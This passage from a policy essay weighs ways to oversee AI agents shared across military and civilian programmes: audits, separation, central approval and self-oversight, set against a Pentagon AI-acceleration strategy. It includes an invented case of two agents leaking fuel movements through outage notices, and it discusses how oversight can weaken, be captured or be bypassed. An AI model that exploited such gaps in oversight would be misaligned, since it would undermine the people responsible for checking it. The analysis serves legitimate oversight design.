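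Several of Hegseth's orders remove barriers between programmes. The department's AI office may order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses a request from that office must justify the refusal within seven days. The strategy also directs the department to use the Genesis platform. The department had already been pursuing central access to data for four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

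Hegseth also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. This would deliver fixes quickly, but it leaves little time to install a version in one programme and watch for faults before the others adopt it.

The strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts. A supplier's usage limits are among the few rules that can apply in every programme using its model. Without them, each programme relies on the law and on its own reviewers. The department's objection to these limits is also reasonable, because a supplier that enforced them by withdrawing the model could disrupt all those programmes at once.

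Contract rules could also support an audit. In October the department issued procurement guidance to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). It could use similar guidance to require logs that auditors can compare.

Hegseth's argument is strongest when an enemy would gain from delay and the military can quickly correct its mistakes. The strategy expects teams to learn from failure, which requires someone to notice it. Operators know when a drone crashes, but if two agents reveal fuel movements through outage notices, both teams see a successful delivery and so don't learn from the failure.

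### Can an extra check make people less careful?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons (Sagan, 2004, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*). A single cause, such as a guard who secretly works for the attackers, could defeat the whole force (common-mode error). Guards might leave the work to one another (social shirking). People who feel safer might also take greater risks (overcompensation).

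An audit could cause overcompensation too. Suppose an engineer at the grid operator catches 90% of bad maintenance schedules before they take effect. Once outside auditors start reading the logs, the operator might decide it no longer needs the engineer's check. If it drops that check and the auditors catch only 60% of bad schedules, months later, the grid becomes less safe.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan that how much extra guards help depends on the figures assumed. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60% effective each and 84% effective together (1 − 0.4²). Three guards together reach 83%, four reach 76%, and six reach 0%.

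Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Three guards together are then 90% effective, and four are almost 92% effective. If the first three guards represent the institutions' own reviewers and the fourth represents an auditor, adding the auditor lowers overall effectiveness under Sagan's assumption and raises it slightly under Bunn's. Bunn had no data to show which assumption was right, but thought Sagan's less plausible because many sites employ large guard forces.

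A later computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. It used a simplified model of a general security system, so it shows how such a system could backfire but not how often that happens.

These models assume that everyone guards the same thing. A cross-programme auditor would mostly look for dangerous combinations that no reviewer currently examines, so there is less existing effort for it to weaken. The risk is greater if the auditor also repeats each institution's routine checks.

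Auditors could measure whether people were becoming careless. Bunn recommends testing guards with mock attacks designed by people outside the guard force. An auditor could place 20 harmless but faulty schedules among the real ones before the first audit and another 20 afterwards. If the engineers caught 18 the first time and only 11 the second, they would probably have become less careful, because luck alone would produce such a large drop less than 2% of the time.

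### Would joined records attract spies?

A joint audit also pools capability. Records of fuel movements and outage notices are more useful to a spy together than separately, and every auditor who can read both is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

Auditors can reduce this risk by destroying the joined copy as soon as they have compared the logs. If the copy existed for two weeks a year, a spy could steal it during only 4% of the year. Two auditors should be present whenever anyone opens it. Bunn notes that guards of nuclear weapons routinely follow such a rule, but a small force may not have enough people for it.

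The findings would still be sensitive after the joined records were deleted, because a list of dangerous combinations would show an attacker where to start. Each institution should therefore receive only what it needs to make its own repairs.

The added danger is smaller where programmes already combine their data. Hegseth's strategy orders the military's components to keep catalogues of their data and how to access it, at every classification level. A spy would want these catalogues whether or not an audit took place. Toh and Ayoub also cite an Army memo of September 2025 about "critical deficiencies" in an AI-enabled battlefield communications system. The Army could not control what users saw or did, which left the system vulnerable to insider threats and data leaks. The Army says it dealt with these problems immediately.

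The objection is stronger for the laboratory, the grid operator and the logistics command, because nobody has yet combined their records. For them, an auditor should start with the few permissions most likely to cause harm and combine only the records needed to check those.

### Could the government capture or dismiss the auditor?

An auditor inside the executive branch would have little job security. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the President can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). If Congress created an independent AI audit commission, the President could therefore dismiss its leaders over an unwelcome report.

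A department can also obstruct an auditor without dismissing anyone. According to *Undoing Accountability*, Pasternak's report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, the Department of Homeland Security denied or revoked its inspector general's access to at least eight databases. The inspector general told Congress that this was impeding a criminal investigation. Pasternak also counts at least four more inspectors general dismissed since President Trump fired 17 in January 2025. One was dismissed the day after publishing a critical report. The timing does not prove that the report was the reason, but other auditors may take the dismissal as a warning.

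Companies can also influence an audit. Toh and Ayoub report that the Defense Department relied on Scale AI, one of its language model vendors, to develop a way to test such models for military use. A vendor may know the technology best, but it has a commercial interest in what counts as a pass.

These problems favour an audit led by GAO, which works for Congress. Blockwood (2026), in *As presidents gain power, who keeps government accountable?*, argues that the Supreme Court's decision makes congressional oversight in general more important. But GAO's usefulness depends on whether Congress is willing to act on its findings, and Toh and Ayoub think Congress has few incentives to challenge the executive on national security. They still want the leaders of the armed services committees to ask GAO to review the department's AI safeguards for privacy and civil rights. Such a review could also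 cover the permissions that different programmes hold.

### Would an audit delay urgent work?

Requiring an audit to finish before every update would conflict with Hegseth's 30-day target. If the auditor took 45 days to examine a new model, the military would either miss the target or install the model unexamined. Programmes could meet the target and still be audited if they ran a short fixed test before installing an update and did the full audit afterwards.

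The strategy created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. If the department required a cross-programme audit only by policy, the board could waive it the next month. Congress would have to write the audit into law to prevent this.

A bill proposed by a Republican and a Democratic senator shows how the government can oversee AI systems while using them. Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, to the Defense Department within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. Because the reports would go to the Defense Department, a civilian user such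 as the grid operator would need another way to receive the warnings.

Some emergencies justify skipping a review. For autonomous weapons, Toh and Ayoub would limit such exceptions to genuine emergencies and give each an end date. They would let agencies waive AI safeguards for at most one year, with a plan to comply. A cross-programme audit could work the same way, letting the logistics command connect a new agent during a war and having auditors examine the connection afterwards.

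Skipping tests can also waste time. The Army spent about $1.5 billion on augmented reality headsets that left most soldiers with at least one physical complaint, and it still had no effective prototype by early 2026. In 2022, an inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the headsets. Earlier tests might have ended the project sooner, though they would not necessarily have saved it.

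Audits also take skilled staff. After the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, called for independent AI audits in 2024, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation replied that policy should help businesses hire more AI developers and engineers instead of "more auditors and lawyers" (ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report*, 2024). Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks, which can adapt more quickly. Such frameworks may suit a company whose own customers bear the results, but they suit a risk between programmes less well, because each institution can reasonably expect another to volunteer.

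Cutting reviewers does not necessarily speed up reviews. Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of 268 major weapons systems. If the workload stays the same, each remaining reviewer has twice as much to do, so either the queue grows or the tests become less thorough.

Supporters of oversight often argue that it speeds up adoption by building trust. This is plausible, since officers may avoid a tool they do not trust. Toh and Ayoub think oversight could have this effect, and GAO notes that the Defense Department gave the same reason for its 2022 plan on Responsible AI, but neither source measures the effect. GenAI.mil gained more than a million users while much of that plan remained unfinished, so a lack of oversight evidently did not deter everyone.

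### Does an audit centralise the power it should check?

An auditor who knew every deployment, permission and weakness of a widely used model would also know a lot about the government's work, and someone who wanted to misuse the model could exploit that knowledge. An official with authority to stop the system everywhere would be more dangerous still, because they could use the same controls to disable institutions that resisted an unlawful order.

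The government should therefore keep these powers apart. Auditors could be allowed to read records but not to change a system, and a different official could be allowed to stop it. A shutdown across several programmes could need the consent of two institutions, or expire after a few days unless they renewed it. These limits would slow the response to a real emergency, so an institution should always be able to stop its own use of the system at once.

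An audit might add little to the powers that already exist. Hegseth's strategy lets one office direct the release of data from across the military. An independent auditor with read-only access would be a check on that office, as long as it reported to someone outside the department.

A less centralised option is to let sector regulators lead. *Requisites for AI Accountability*, from the telecommunications agency NTIA, reports that many commenters thought accountability measures should be tailored to the sector that uses the AI. The agency proposed combining this with technical capacity that serves all sectors, and favoured stricter obligations for riskier systems.

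In the invented example, an energy regulator would examine the grid agent, and the Defense Department's inspector general would examine the supply planner. Both would use the same technical team to test the model. The energy regulator would know what a safe outage schedule looks like, which a general AI auditor might not. But neither office would be responsible for the link between outage notices and fuel movements. The shared team would therefore need an explicit duty to compare the two systems, and the security clearances to do so.

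### When is each policy the better choice?

A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on cost. Let h be the expected yearly harm from dangerous combinations if nobody looks for them. Suppose separation prevents 80% of that harm and costs 10 a year in lost benefits, while an audit prevents 60% and costs 1. The total yearly cost is then

- h if each institution oversees only itself
- 1 + 0.4h with an audit
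- 10 + 0.2h with separation

With these invented numbers, the audit is the best choice when h is between about 1.7 and 45. If h is lower, the harm is too small to justify an audit, and if h is higher, the extra protection from separation is worth the lost benefits.

The range depends on the kind of harm. An audit is less useful against irreversible harm, such as the release of a secret, because it often finds the problem afterwards. If an audit prevented only 20% of the harm, separation would be better once h exceeded 15. Separation would also be the better choice more often if the programmes had little to gain from each other. If separation cost 2 instead of 10, and the audit still prevented 60% of the harm, separation would be better whenever h exceeded 5.

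The calculation leaves out correlated failure. Programmes that share a model need a tested backup, possibly from a second supplier, even if they are otherwise completely separate.

Central approval makes most sense for the few uses that could do great damage and are not urgent. One example is letting an agent operate the switches on a power grid, because an expert team could spend weeks deciding whether to allow it. Self-oversight is enough for an assistant that drafts routine letters from public information and has no access to anything else.

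A government can use all four policies at once. In the invented example, the logistics command could keep its depot locations on a separate system that no shared agent can read. The energy ministry could require central approval before any agent controls a switch. The three institutions could leave their drafting assistants as they are and have auditors examine everything else together, starting with the requests from the command to the grid operator.
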